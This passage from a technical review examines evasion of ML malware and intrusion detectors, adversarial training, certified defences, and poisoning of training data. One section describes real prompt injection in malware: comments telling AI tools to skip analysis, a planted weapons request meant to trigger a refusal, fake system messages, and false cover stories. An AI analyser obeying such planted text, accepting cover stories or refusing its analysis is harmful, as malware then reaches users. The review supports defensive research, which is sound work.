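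Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone designing such an attack should specify four constraints: the changes the attacker can make automatically, the behaviour that must survive (with tests to check it), what would make the result look plausible to a person, and the preprocessing it must withstand, such as software that strips out unused code. They found that earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed to withstand preprocessing. One attack added permissions that an Android app never used, which a simple check for unused permissions would have removed.

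They also proved that a working evasive program can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the detector. The reverse also holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change, which is true of the pixels in an image but rarely of a program. Failed attacks in feature space are therefore more informative than successful ones. Zaro's random forest withstood an exact search over the permitted changes to traffic, so real traffic within the same limits could do no better against it. Raj and colleagues' forest collapsed under attack in feature space, but that result doesn't show whether real traffic could evade it.

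These constraints are not always much of an obstacle, though. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that met all four and tested it on DREBIN, a detector that checks which components an Android app contains. They trained DREBIN on apps from a collection of about 170,000. Their software copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the copied code never ran. Except for apps on which the software crashed, it produced an evasive version of every malicious app that DREBIN had caught, taking a few minutes per app on average. The attacker in this experiment had complete knowledge of the detector, and the experiment didn't include tools that monitor apps as they run. But the need to keep the program working, which is awkward for someone altering packets, was fairly easy to meet by adding code that does nothing.

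### What attackers have been caught doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real attackers who had used methods from the research literature. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which were passed to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

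In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. Academic papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but this contest suggests that doing so leaves out the attacker's time, which may matter more.

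Another reason for doubt is that a model is usually only one part of a system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The top layers block most attacks, often without deep learning. The filter's response is delayed and depends on all the layers, so someone testing messages against it would struggle to tell which layer had caught them.

Gradient attacks would be very hard to spot, so the lack of evidence for them is a weaker sign of their absence than it seems. An analyst can't tell from a finished file how its author chose the changes, and a successful evasion may leave no incident to report. The phishing sample contains pages that the detector was unsure about, so it also misses the most successful evasions, which the detector confidently passed as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and on whether real attackers compute gradients, they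 conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Even if they are right, their evidence gives defenders little reassurance: simple tricks still work on modern detectors, so attackers have had little reason to try anything harder.

### Attacking yesterday's model

Organisations retrain detectors to keep up with new threats and changes in ordinary traffic, so an attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much this hinders an attacker who has every other advantage, including full knowledge of the model as it stood on one day and direct control of its input features.

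They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a collection of recorded traffic divided by day: a plain neural network, a convolutional network, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features like the detector in the worked example. They attacked each with FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. They then retrained the detectors daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far, with no altered inputs, and attacked again using the old gradients. The table gives each detector's percentage accuracy under PGD, with its detection rate in brackets.

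| Detector | No attack | Attack on the same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 99.7 (100) | 75.0 (50.1) | 94.6 (89.6) | 92.9 (86.1) |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 (100) | 58.4 (92.0) | 93.0 (96.9) | 97.1 (98.2) |
| Linear SVM | 99.8 (100) | 15.0 (0) | 99.8 (100) | 99.8 (100) |

All three detectors lost accuracy on the day of the attack, and a single retraining brought each back above 90%. The same happened with the other two attacks.

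The detection rates are less reassuring, because the plain network, which had caught essentially every attack before, still missed 10% after one retraining and 14% after two. For the convolutional network, accuracy makes the danger look greater than it was. Like Raj and colleagues, elShehaby and Matrawy also altered the harmless traffic in the test set, and their figures imply that this network flagged about 75% of it. The network still caught 92% of the attacks, so the evasion mostly failed.

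The experiment also used only three days of traffic from one dataset. That dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, contains different attacks on different days, so each retraining may have changed the models more than a normal day's traffic would. The attacker in the experiment also stops learning about the model, whereas a real attacker who could obtain it once might be able to obtain it again or keep a surrogate up to date.

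Using old gradients against a retrained model is a kind of transfer attack, from yesterday's model to today's, and other experiments have found that transfer works well. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, calculated attacks on one neural network and tested them on fifteen detectors of different kinds. The three most effective methods had median success rates of 82% to 88%. A day's retraining is unlikely to change a detector more than replacing it with a different type of model would. The two experiments used different data and probably different sizes of change, which may explain why their results conflict. Until someone tests both kinds of transfer on the same traffic, it is hard to say how much protection retraining gives. It probably gives none against random padding, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, because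 padding never depended on the model.

### Detectors that attackers can study

An attacker can install an antivirus product on an isolated machine and test versions of a file until one gets through, without needing gradients. The sceptics' best argument, that outsiders can't see the detector, therefore doesn't apply to antivirus software. Criminals have also paid for this testing through services such as Scan4You, a website that let malware authors check files against dozens of antivirus products without the vendors receiving the samples. In 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison. The file generators described earlier also did far better when they could test files directly against a product.

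The best-known evasion of a product built around machine learning also worked without gradients. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a way past CylancePROTECT. By studying the software, they found that it too readily classified files as safe if they resembled a particular harmless program. When they added content from that program to malicious files, most of their samples got through. Cylance disputed that the method worked universally, and issued a fix.

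An attack using gradients did work in an experiment on Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain that running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail instead checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools it uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has released to the public. At the time, the public version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could calculate the gradients of Gmail's version.

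The researchers found that changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases. Gmail might then send a malicious PDF to a scanner for Windows programs, which isn't designed to recognise malicious PDFs. With Google's permission, and sending malware only to themselves, the researchers confirmed that altered files could get past the whole system. However, the 90% figure measures how often they fooled Magika, and they present the complete evasion as a proof of concept.

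Google had reason to use Magika, which it says improved the F1 score for identifying file types by 12% over the previous rules and allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners for malicious documents. Magika's designers had said they hadn't built it to resist attack, but Gmail's protection had come to depend on it for some types of file.

Google has since deployed a version that Nasr and colleagues hardened. Its defense relies partly on details that Google keeps secret. Against this version, an attacker with large resources who changes 50 bytes succeeds 20% of the time. The success rate could be higher, because nothing stops a malware author from changing more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and count bytes mainly to compare how difficult the attacks are.

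The conditions for a white-box attack, which sceptics consider very unlikely for network detectors, existed in one of the world's largest email services simply because the company had published a useful model. Researchers carried out the attack, so it does not prove that criminals compute gradients.

### Adversarial training

The resources defenders should put into hardening a model depend on who can study it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks are resource-intensive and do little to protect network detectors. These defences are easier to justify where attackers can buy or download the detector.

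Any such defence needs testing by someone who knows how it works and tries to break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Those seven made gradients hard to follow without removing the underlying weakness, so they stopped standard attacks but not attacks adapted to them.

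Adversarial training, the most common way to harden a model, means training it on altered inputs with the correct labels. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model *f*, *y* is the correct label, and no feature may change by more than ε. Training alternates between the inner part, which finds the change to an input that increases the model's error the most, and the outer part, which adjusts the model to reduce its error on that altered input.

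If the detector adds up weighted features, the worst change is the one calculated in the worked example. It does more damage when the weights are large, so training discourages large weights. For a neural network, PGD approximates the worst change, and each step requires another gradient calculation. A ten-step attack means each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Nasir and colleagues developed a variant that concentrates on the network layers that altered inputs disturb most. They report about 18% extra computation and 95.01% accuracy on unaltered traffic.

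Alatawi's study, the broadest comparison of defences for network detectors, tested eight attacks, fifteen models and three defences on 6.3 million flows. Without a defence, 56% of the altered attacks got through on average. (The abstract gives 41%, but 56% matches the detection rates reported in the paper.) The next table shows the percentage that got through each defence, for all eight attacks together and for two of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that will alter the verdict. The version used here measures the size of a change by the largest change to any one feature.

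| Defence | All eight attacks | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ordinary models combined | 52–60 | 98 | 9 |
| Adversarial training of single models | 25 | 5 | 39 |
| Adversarial training of a combined model | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Combining ordinary models barely helped overall, probably because they shared the same weaknesses. Adversarial training did much better against PGD attacks but worse against Carlini–Wagner attacks. Using both defenses together cut the success rate of every attack to zero except one that estimates gradients from queries, which still succeeded 27% of the time.

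The 3% result may not hold outside this test. Alatawi altered features rather than real packets, and used the same eight attacks, calculated on the same neural network, to train and test the defended model. The model may therefore have learned to recognise marks left by those tools. The marks are evidently distinctive, because a second model correctly identified the tool behind each altered flow 97% of the time. An attacker who used another method, or who calculated changes against the defended model itself, might leave different marks. Alatawi didn't test an attacker who adapts, and warns against treating the result as a general guarantee.

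LightGBM resisted the attacks best of the undefended models, but its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless traffic, compared with about 1% for the random forest. At 6%, a network with a million harmless events a day would produce about 60,000 false alerts. Some of LightGBM's resistance may come from raising alerts more readily.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found almost no benefit from adversarial training. In their tests, a group of models trained on PGD examples was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than a group trained normally. The tests included attacks that shift the general statistics of the traffic instead of following a gradient, and training on PGD examples did little against those. This fits Alatawi's results if adversarial training mainly protects against attacks like those in the training data.

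Olukola and Rahimi propose looking for signs of tampering, such as disagreement between models. Unlike Alatawi, they tested their defence against attacks adapted to it with knowledge of its design. These attacks succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but Olukola and Rahimi tried just two, which they acknowledge is a small number. They also set the tampering alarm to a false positive rate of 10%, which would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day on the million-event network.

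### Scores that can only rise

Adding harmless content was enough to fool both CylancePROTECT and DREBIN. A monotonic classifier prevents this because it is trained so that increasing a feature never lowers the score. If every feature of *x′* is at least as high as in *x*, then *s*(*x′*) ≥ *s*(*x*). If the classifier catches a file, it will therefore also catch that file with anything added. The attack on DREBIN only added components to apps, so it could not have worked against a monotonic classifier.

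The guarantee depends on how the software computes the features. Adding content can never lower a count, but it can lower a proportion. For example, padding a file with one byte value reduces the share of all the others in EMBER's byte frequencies. A designer would have to replace such features for the guarantee to hold.

The classifier also can no longer use any evidence that a file is harmless. The detector in the worked example would lose its weight of −1 on the second feature. It would still give the malicious input a score of 3, but the score of a harmless program with features (1, 2, 1.5) would rise from 0.75 to 2.75 and set off an alert. Raising the threshold would prevent this false alert, but the detector would then miss more malware.

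An attacker who knows about the defence can try removing or disguising the suspicious parts of the file instead of adding to it. This is harder, because those parts usually do something the attacker needs, but malware authors have long compressed or encrypted their programs to hide the contents.

### Certified smoothing

Certified smoothing protects against every change up to a certain size, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The detector makes many copies of an input with random noise added, classifies each copy, and goes with the majority. If a share *p* of the noisy copies come out as malicious, then no change smaller than

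*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can reverse the verdict. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. The size of a change is its straight-line distance across all the features. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. Since the detector can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. Adding noise to a program's bytes makes little sense, so versions for files hide or delete random parts and take a vote on what remains.

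More noise gives a larger *R* but makes harmless and malicious inputs harder to tell apart, so the detector becomes less accurate. The method also takes a lot of computing. With 1,000 copies of each input, a detector on a network with 50,000 connections an hour would have to make 50 million classifications an hour.

Adapting doesn't help an attacker whose changes stay within *R*, a guarantee that none of the experiments on adversarial training can establish. But a larger change may work, so the guarantee has the same weakness as ε when attackers aren't limited to small changes.

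### Choosing and weighting features

Defenders can leave out the features that attackers can most easily alter, without changing how the model learns. elShehaby and Matrawy developed a score for how easily someone could change each traffic feature by sending different packets. A detector that uses only the hard-to-change features leaves an attacker little to manipulate. It also defeats an attacker who guesses that it relies on commonly used features, and it needs less computation because it computes fewer features.

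Discarding features that attackers can manipulate also removes whatever those features contributed to detection. In Zaro's experiment, a strict rule would have discarded about half of the features. Few features are entirely beyond an attacker's influence. For example, an attacker doesn't write a server's replies but can make them longer by requesting a larger page.

Another option is to keep the features but spread the model's weight over more of them, so that an attacker has to change more to get the same effect. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, does this. In Pierazzi and colleagues' test, it caught 69% of malicious apps (4,108 of 5,952) before any attack, compared with 90% for ordinary DREBIN. They used each model's default threshold, so the false positive rates may differ too. Their attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but it still succeeded every time.

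## Text planted to mislead language models that analyse malware

To get a file past EMBER, an attacker has to change numbers that software computes from the file. A language model instead reads text taken from the file, such as comments, readable strings and the names of functions the file calls, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection by planting an instruction in that text.

Suppose a security team uses a language model to judge scripts. Its software combines the team's instructions with the text of each script and sends them to the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Nothing in the sequence reliably separates the instructions from the script. Developers train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, and the team can put markers around the script, but the training doesn't always work and an attacker can imitate the markers. *Ignore all instructions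 and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that a model may obey a sentence in the file if it doesn't strictly separate the analyst's question from the file's contents.

Planted text can change a language model's task, for example by replacing the question or by getting the model to answer in a form that the team's software can't use. Adding content to a file can shift the score EMBER gives it, but doesn't change how EMBER calculates that score. The attacker doesn't need a gradient or a long series of queries to plant text, and can paste the same text into any number of files. Putting the text in a comment also won't break a script, because the computer ignores comments when it runs the script. But the attacker has no formula for choosing the words, and the model may treat them as a sign of malice.

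### Three aims

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) sorts attacks on phishing detectors by the effect the attacker wants, and much the same division works for malware.

The most obvious aim is to make the model judge a malicious file harmless. An attacker might tell the model to report the file as safe, or give it an innocent explanation for what the file does.

An attacker may also try to make the model refuse or abandon the analysis, perhaps by planting a request that the model's safety training leads it to decline. How much this helps the attacker depends on the surrounding software. If the software lets a file through whenever the model gives no answer, a refusal has the same effect as a verdict that the file is harmless.

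Attackers can also pad a malicious file or email with large amounts of harmless text. The padding may push the malicious part outside the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) or make it a tiny share of what the model reads. Padding usually contains no instructions, so it is closer to the harmless code that attackers add to fool numerical classifiers, although some security companies call it prompt injection too.

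### Planted text in real attacks

Fetterman, of Cisco's security research group Talos, traced planted text through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Its author put a comment at the top telling AI tools they needn't analyse the script, along with a false account of what it did. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Attackers took another such text from a red-teaming instructor, who teaches people to attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), that text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real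 attack.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so a 35% chance would be well worth the attempt wherever a language model makes the final decision. The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is, because Talos searches for files that contain this kind of text.

*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used to install malware on the systems of a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help with a weapon of mass destruction. ESET thinks the group hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code, but doesn't report that any product stopped its analysis.

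A program for Macs contained a more elaborate attempt. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) attributes the program to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program's author embedded 38 fake system messages, most of them reporting errors, formatted like the internal messages of an AI analysis tool. SentinelLABS concluded that the aim was to make the tool abort, cut short or refuse its analysis, but didn't show this happening to any product. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal missed the file for at least a month, but this isn't evidence that the messages worked, because those scanners don't follow instructions in a file.

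In email, hidden text is far more often used to dilute a phishing message with unrelated content than to give a model commands. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, a May 2026 post for the email security company Sublime Security, Bertiger and Wescott describe two phishing emails, one with part of a genuine shopping newsletter hidden in it and the other with a passage of fiction. Sublime's product caught both, and Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Overt commands made up less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime saw. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe one of these rarer cases, in which the hidden text imitated browser data and an AI assistant's own reasoning. Sublime flagged those emails too, partly because of a suspicious redirect and an unfamiliar sender.

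Hiding bulk text in emails is not new. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* calls the technique "hidden text salting" and finds it widespread in malicious emails. It can also affect older kinds of filter.

ESET, SentinelLABS and Sublime therefore provide good evidence that attackers are trying to mislead language models, but no evidence that they have succeeded against a product in use. But as with gradient attacks, a successful evasion may go unreported because nobody notices it.

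### Commands and cover stories

A model that ignores commands planted in malware may still be misled by a false description of the program. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of text on 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified, adding the text without changing what the programs did. Gemini changed its verdict to "harmless" for 30 of the programs when the text gave a coherent but false account of what the program was, and for none when the text gave overt commands.

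GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated an altered program harmless, but GPT rated 25 of the 35 below "malicious", and Claude 15. The text didn't cause all of these lower ratings. Choi and colleagues chose the programs by Gemini's verdicts, and their figures show that GPT had rated at least nine of its 25 as only "suspicious" before the change. A lower rating can help an attacker if analysts deal with the most severe alerts first. The models' reported confidence also fell for some verdicts that didn't change.

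Gemini was the oldest of the three models, which may explain part of the gap. The false story also has to suit the program to work. In a test of 40 malicious Linux programs, most of a type that the story fitted less well, Gemini called 16 harmless, while the other two models rated almost none below "malicious".

These results show a limit to the usual explanation of prompt injection, that the model mistakes the file for its instructions. A model that accepts a cover story is still doing the task it was given, but it treats the malware author's claims as evidence.

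### Separating deception from file size

The largest experiment on planted comments comes from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network. In March 2026 its researchers noticed scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of repetitive lines, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. To find out whether this helps, they took 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive, scattered between 1 and 1,000 comments through each, and asked seven language models for verdicts. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) covers 18,400 calls to the models. (Seven models judging 23 versions of 100 scripts would need only 16,100, so the averages may include an eighth model or some repeated runs.)

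| Planted comments as a share of the file | Average detection rate, % |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3 |
| Under 1% | 53.3 |
| 1–10% | 77.0 |
| 25–50% | 97.9 |
| Over 50% | 98.9 |

Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone" and concludes that a few comments make the models more likely to judge a file harmless, while a large number reveals the attack. But the rows contain different files. Twenty comments might fill half of a tiny script and far less than 1% of one that includes a large code library. The group under 1% is therefore probably weighted towards large files, and the groups over 25% towards small ones. Cloudflare's other breakdown shows that size alone makes a very large difference.

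| File size | Scripts | Detected with no planted comments, % | With 1 comment, % | With 20 comments, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 99.0 |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 12.3 |

This table compares the same scripts with and without comments, so it is a much better test of deception. Weighted by the number of scripts in each row, the average detection rate was 66.8% with no planted comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20, so adding 20 comments made almost no difference.

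The mix of file sizes could explain the whole fall to 53.3%. Without planted comments, the models caught about 91% of the scripts up to 3 MB and 17.6% of the larger ones. Large scripts made up a third of the collection. If they made up 51% of the group with under 1% comments, that group's detection rate would be 53.3% even if the comments had no effect. Cloudflare doesn't give the actual proportion. The 99% rate for files full of comments is also unsurprising, because the models caught nearly all small scripts anyway, although the rise from 94.1% to 99.0% for the smallest scripts suggests that the comments made detection somewhat more likely.

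With 20 comments, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, a large drop that the averages don't show. The rates of the other six changed by between −5 and +10 percentage points. The 90% is odd because it implies that the model flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest scripts, although it could read no more than 376 KB of each. It may have been treating long or obscure code as suspicious in itself, and the comments may have weakened that tendency.

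For files over 3 MB, detection was between 12% and 18% at every comment count in the table. Cloudflare attributes this both to malicious code falling outside the context window and to models missing malicious code among harmless library code. The figures don't show how much each contributed, because even the largest context window held only 2.8 MB, so no model processed any of these files in full. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code within the context window, but doesn't report how often.

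The experiment also could not measure false positive rates, because every script in it was malicious or abusive. A model that flagged any file containing a message to AI reviewers would have scored very well. That rule might be reasonable, although Cloudflare warns that honest developers of AI applications sometimes write long instructions for AI tools in their code.

At 1,000 comments, some of the most capable models failed differently, by refusing to answer or returning garbled text. A system that blocks a script only when the model clearly labels it "malicious" would then let the script through.

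### Getting the whole file read

A practical remedy for dilution is to shrink the file before the model reads it. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for packages of JavaScript code that programmers download and reuse. Attackers have hidden malware in such packages on a large scale. In June 2026, an attacker compromised a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads and stored malicious code in it as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 MB, too large for many language models to read.

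The tool first decodes disguised code. It then splits the file into the modules its developer bundled together, discards code that can't affect any sensitive operation (such as sending data over the internet), and shortens very long names and values. If the result is still too large, the model reads only the three modules with the most operations of the kind malware uses.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tried this on 512 large files, 166 of them malicious, with three language models and two ways of questioning them. The scanners could analyse only 69% to 86% of the files without the tool, but at least 98.8% with it. In the best case, the share of malware missed fell from 34.3% to 15.7%. The false positive rate rose by at most 1.7 percentage points. Unlike Cloudflare's experiment, this one included harmless files, so the gain can't come simply from flagging more files of every kind.

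Much of the improvement comes from how Noirot Ferrand and colleagues scored files that a scanner couldn't read. They counted these files as harmless, reasoning that a package registry publishes too many files for people to check the unread ones by hand. This is realistic, but it means that without the tool, an attacker could evade detection just by making a file too long. The tool leaves a smaller gap, in that an attacker can try to make the malicious module rank fourth, too low for the model to read. Some of the malware it missed was in modules ranked too low.

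### Defences for language-model analysts

Fetterman mainly advises building analysis tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Koide and colleagues do this for phishing pages by enclosing each page in markers that an attacker can't predict and telling the model to trust nothing between them. They also supply a list of well-known brands' genuine web addresses and reject any answer in the wrong format. Together these measures reduced how often prompt injection succeeded on several models, but Koide and colleagues accept that the models remain susceptible.

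A model that has been warned about planted text can still misjudge many malicious programs. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that an attacker controls a file's strings and metadata, and that it should verify any claim the file makes about itself. In a fresh run of their experiment, this reduced the number of malicious programs that Gemini called harmless from 29 of 35 to 15. They propose that ordinary software should check such claims before the model sees them. If a program contains the name of a well-known company, the software can examine the program's digital signature and mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. This is a sensible defence against false claims, but their experiment tested only the warning.

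Cloudflare recommends deleting all comments from code before analysis, which would have defeated every comment it planted. An unrelated paper also called *ALIBI* (2026), about models that search source code for vulnerabilities, rejects this because comments help the models find flaws. One of its alternatives calls a model twice. In the first call, the model judges the code without comments. In the second, it sees the comments but may change the verdict only if it finds a real mistake in the first analysis.

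Each recommendation may be right for its own purpose. Code with an accidental flaw usually has an honest author, whose comments explain what the code should do, whereas a malware author's comments are much less useful. But deleting comments doesn't help with compiled programs, which have none. Planted text in those programs is mixed in with the other strings, and deleting all the strings would discard useful evidence, such as the address of the attacker's server.

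Defenders can also search for the planted text. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable, because it must be readable for a language model to act on it. This is convincing for text addressed to AI tools, which few legitimate programs contain, but less so for cover stories, which imitate the product descriptions found in ordinary software.

A system should never treat a model's refusal to analyse a file as a verdict that the file is harmless. The attempts that ESET and SentinelLABS describe would achieve little against a system that sent every refusal, garbled answer or half-read file to another detector or a person. However, ESET warns that attackers could deliberately trigger human review to cause delays. If a model failed to answer for 0.1% of a million files a day, analysts would have 1,000 extra cases daily. Sending these files to another automated detector first would keep most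 of them away from the analysts.

In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, argues for several layers of detection and says some of them may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. If planted text misled a language model 35% of the time and a separate scanner missed 10% of malware, only 3.5% would get past both, provided their errors were independent. But the errors may not be independent, because planted text can affect scanners too. Choi and colleagues found that Windows Defender, which doesn't interpret the text, no longer detected 10 of 39 programs after they added it, probably because it disturbed the patterns Defender looks for. Running the file in a sandbox is a better complement to a language model, because planted text doesn't change what a program does when it runs.

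## How corrupted training data disables a detector

An attacker who can add material to a detector's training data can change the detector itself, and may then not need to disguise anything. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how little material this can take. The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, by adding spam messages that each contained about 90,000 common words to its training data. When these messages made up 1% of the data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack had little direct effect on how the filter handled spam, but users who keep losing real messages will start searching their spam folders or switch the filter off, and then they see the spam anyway.

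SpamBayes learns a score for each word from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam):

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, as in the experiment, and that "meeting" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 0.05, so it is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 attack messages, "meeting" appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.51. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so that evidence is gone. Rarer words fare worse. A colleague's surname that appeared in 10 legitimate messages and no spam goes from 0 to 0.91, and now counts heavily towards spam. (SpamBayes also adjusts the scores of rare words slightly, which this example leaves out.)

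The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the data. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. The idea wasn't entirely new. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 test by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which adding common words to spam lowered a filter's precision from 84% to 67%.

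Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a specific message, as a company might to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, they changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Flooding the filter with common words is *indiscriminate poisoning*, which makes a detector worse for everyone who uses it. Blocking the rival's bid is *targeted poisoning*, which changes the verdict only on one item or a narrow group. Targeted poisoning can also protect an attack by teaching a detector that a certain piece of malware is harmless. A *backdoor* is more flexible. The attacker teaches the detector to associate a hidden pattern, called a trigger, with harmless files, and can later add the trigger to any malware.

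### How outsiders' files reach the training data

Malware classifiers need far more examples than most companies could collect themselves. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Harmless programs are especially hard to cover because there are so many kinds and versions. Security companies therefore get many of their files from shared collections such as VirusTotal, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file.

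Attackers can also corrupt training data by submitting false user reports. Microsoft's security guidance *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone reporting an antivirus program as malware so that a detector learns to block it.

An attacker usually can't choose a file's label in a shared collection, because antivirus products assign the labels. But these products often check for short, exact patterns from known malware, while a machine-learning detector mostly uses broader properties of the file. A small edit to a file can therefore reverse its label but leave the properties the detector learns from mostly unchanged.

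Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, showed that this works on harmless Android apps. They added a small piece of known malware that never runs, placed it where common detectors don't look, and submitted 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged as malicious, by an average of 13 of 62 products. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no product flagged any of them.

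*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altering Windows files could reverse their labels in both directions. Altering 30 harmless programs raised their average number of detections on VirusTotal from 0 to 25.9. Altering 30 malicious programs lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many to pass as harmless. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flag it, so the harmless programs would probably be mislabeled and the malicious ones would probably still be labeled correctly. On this evidence, it is much easier to make a detector block harmless software than to make it accept malware.

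### What false labels do to a detector

Lan and colleagues then measured the damage, simulating the poisoned labels to avoid contaminating VirusTotal any further. Indiscriminate poisoning was much less effective than it had been against SpamBayes. With thresholds set for a 0.1% false positive rate, poisoning 1% of the training data lowered a neural network's detection rate from 54.9% to 43.3%. The best model, which used decision trees, fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%, a drop smaller than its normal variation between runs. With 10% of the data poisoned, the neural network caught 6.2% of malware, while the decision-tree model still caught 76.8%. Poisoning was probably more effective against SpamBayes because one email can contain nearly every word in the filter's vocabulary, whereas one app can't have nearly every feature.

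Targeted poisoning needed far less data. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding five slightly altered copies of its features, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 33,000 apps. At a 1% false positive rate, the tree-based model flagged the real TikTok as malware in every run, and its detection rate for malware hardly changed. At the stricter 0.1% rate, the model never flagged TikTok when five copies were added, but it did so half the time with 50. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection, though random forests using two other sets of features still flagged TikTok in at least 80% of runs.

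Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across eight kinds of Windows detector. They labeled the training files with 13 antivirus products, and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 passed it. Their targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. With 100 poisoned files for each target, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average. The poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data for each target, or 3.7% for all 60 together. The average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in any setting.

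### Mislabelled malware and a steady F1 score

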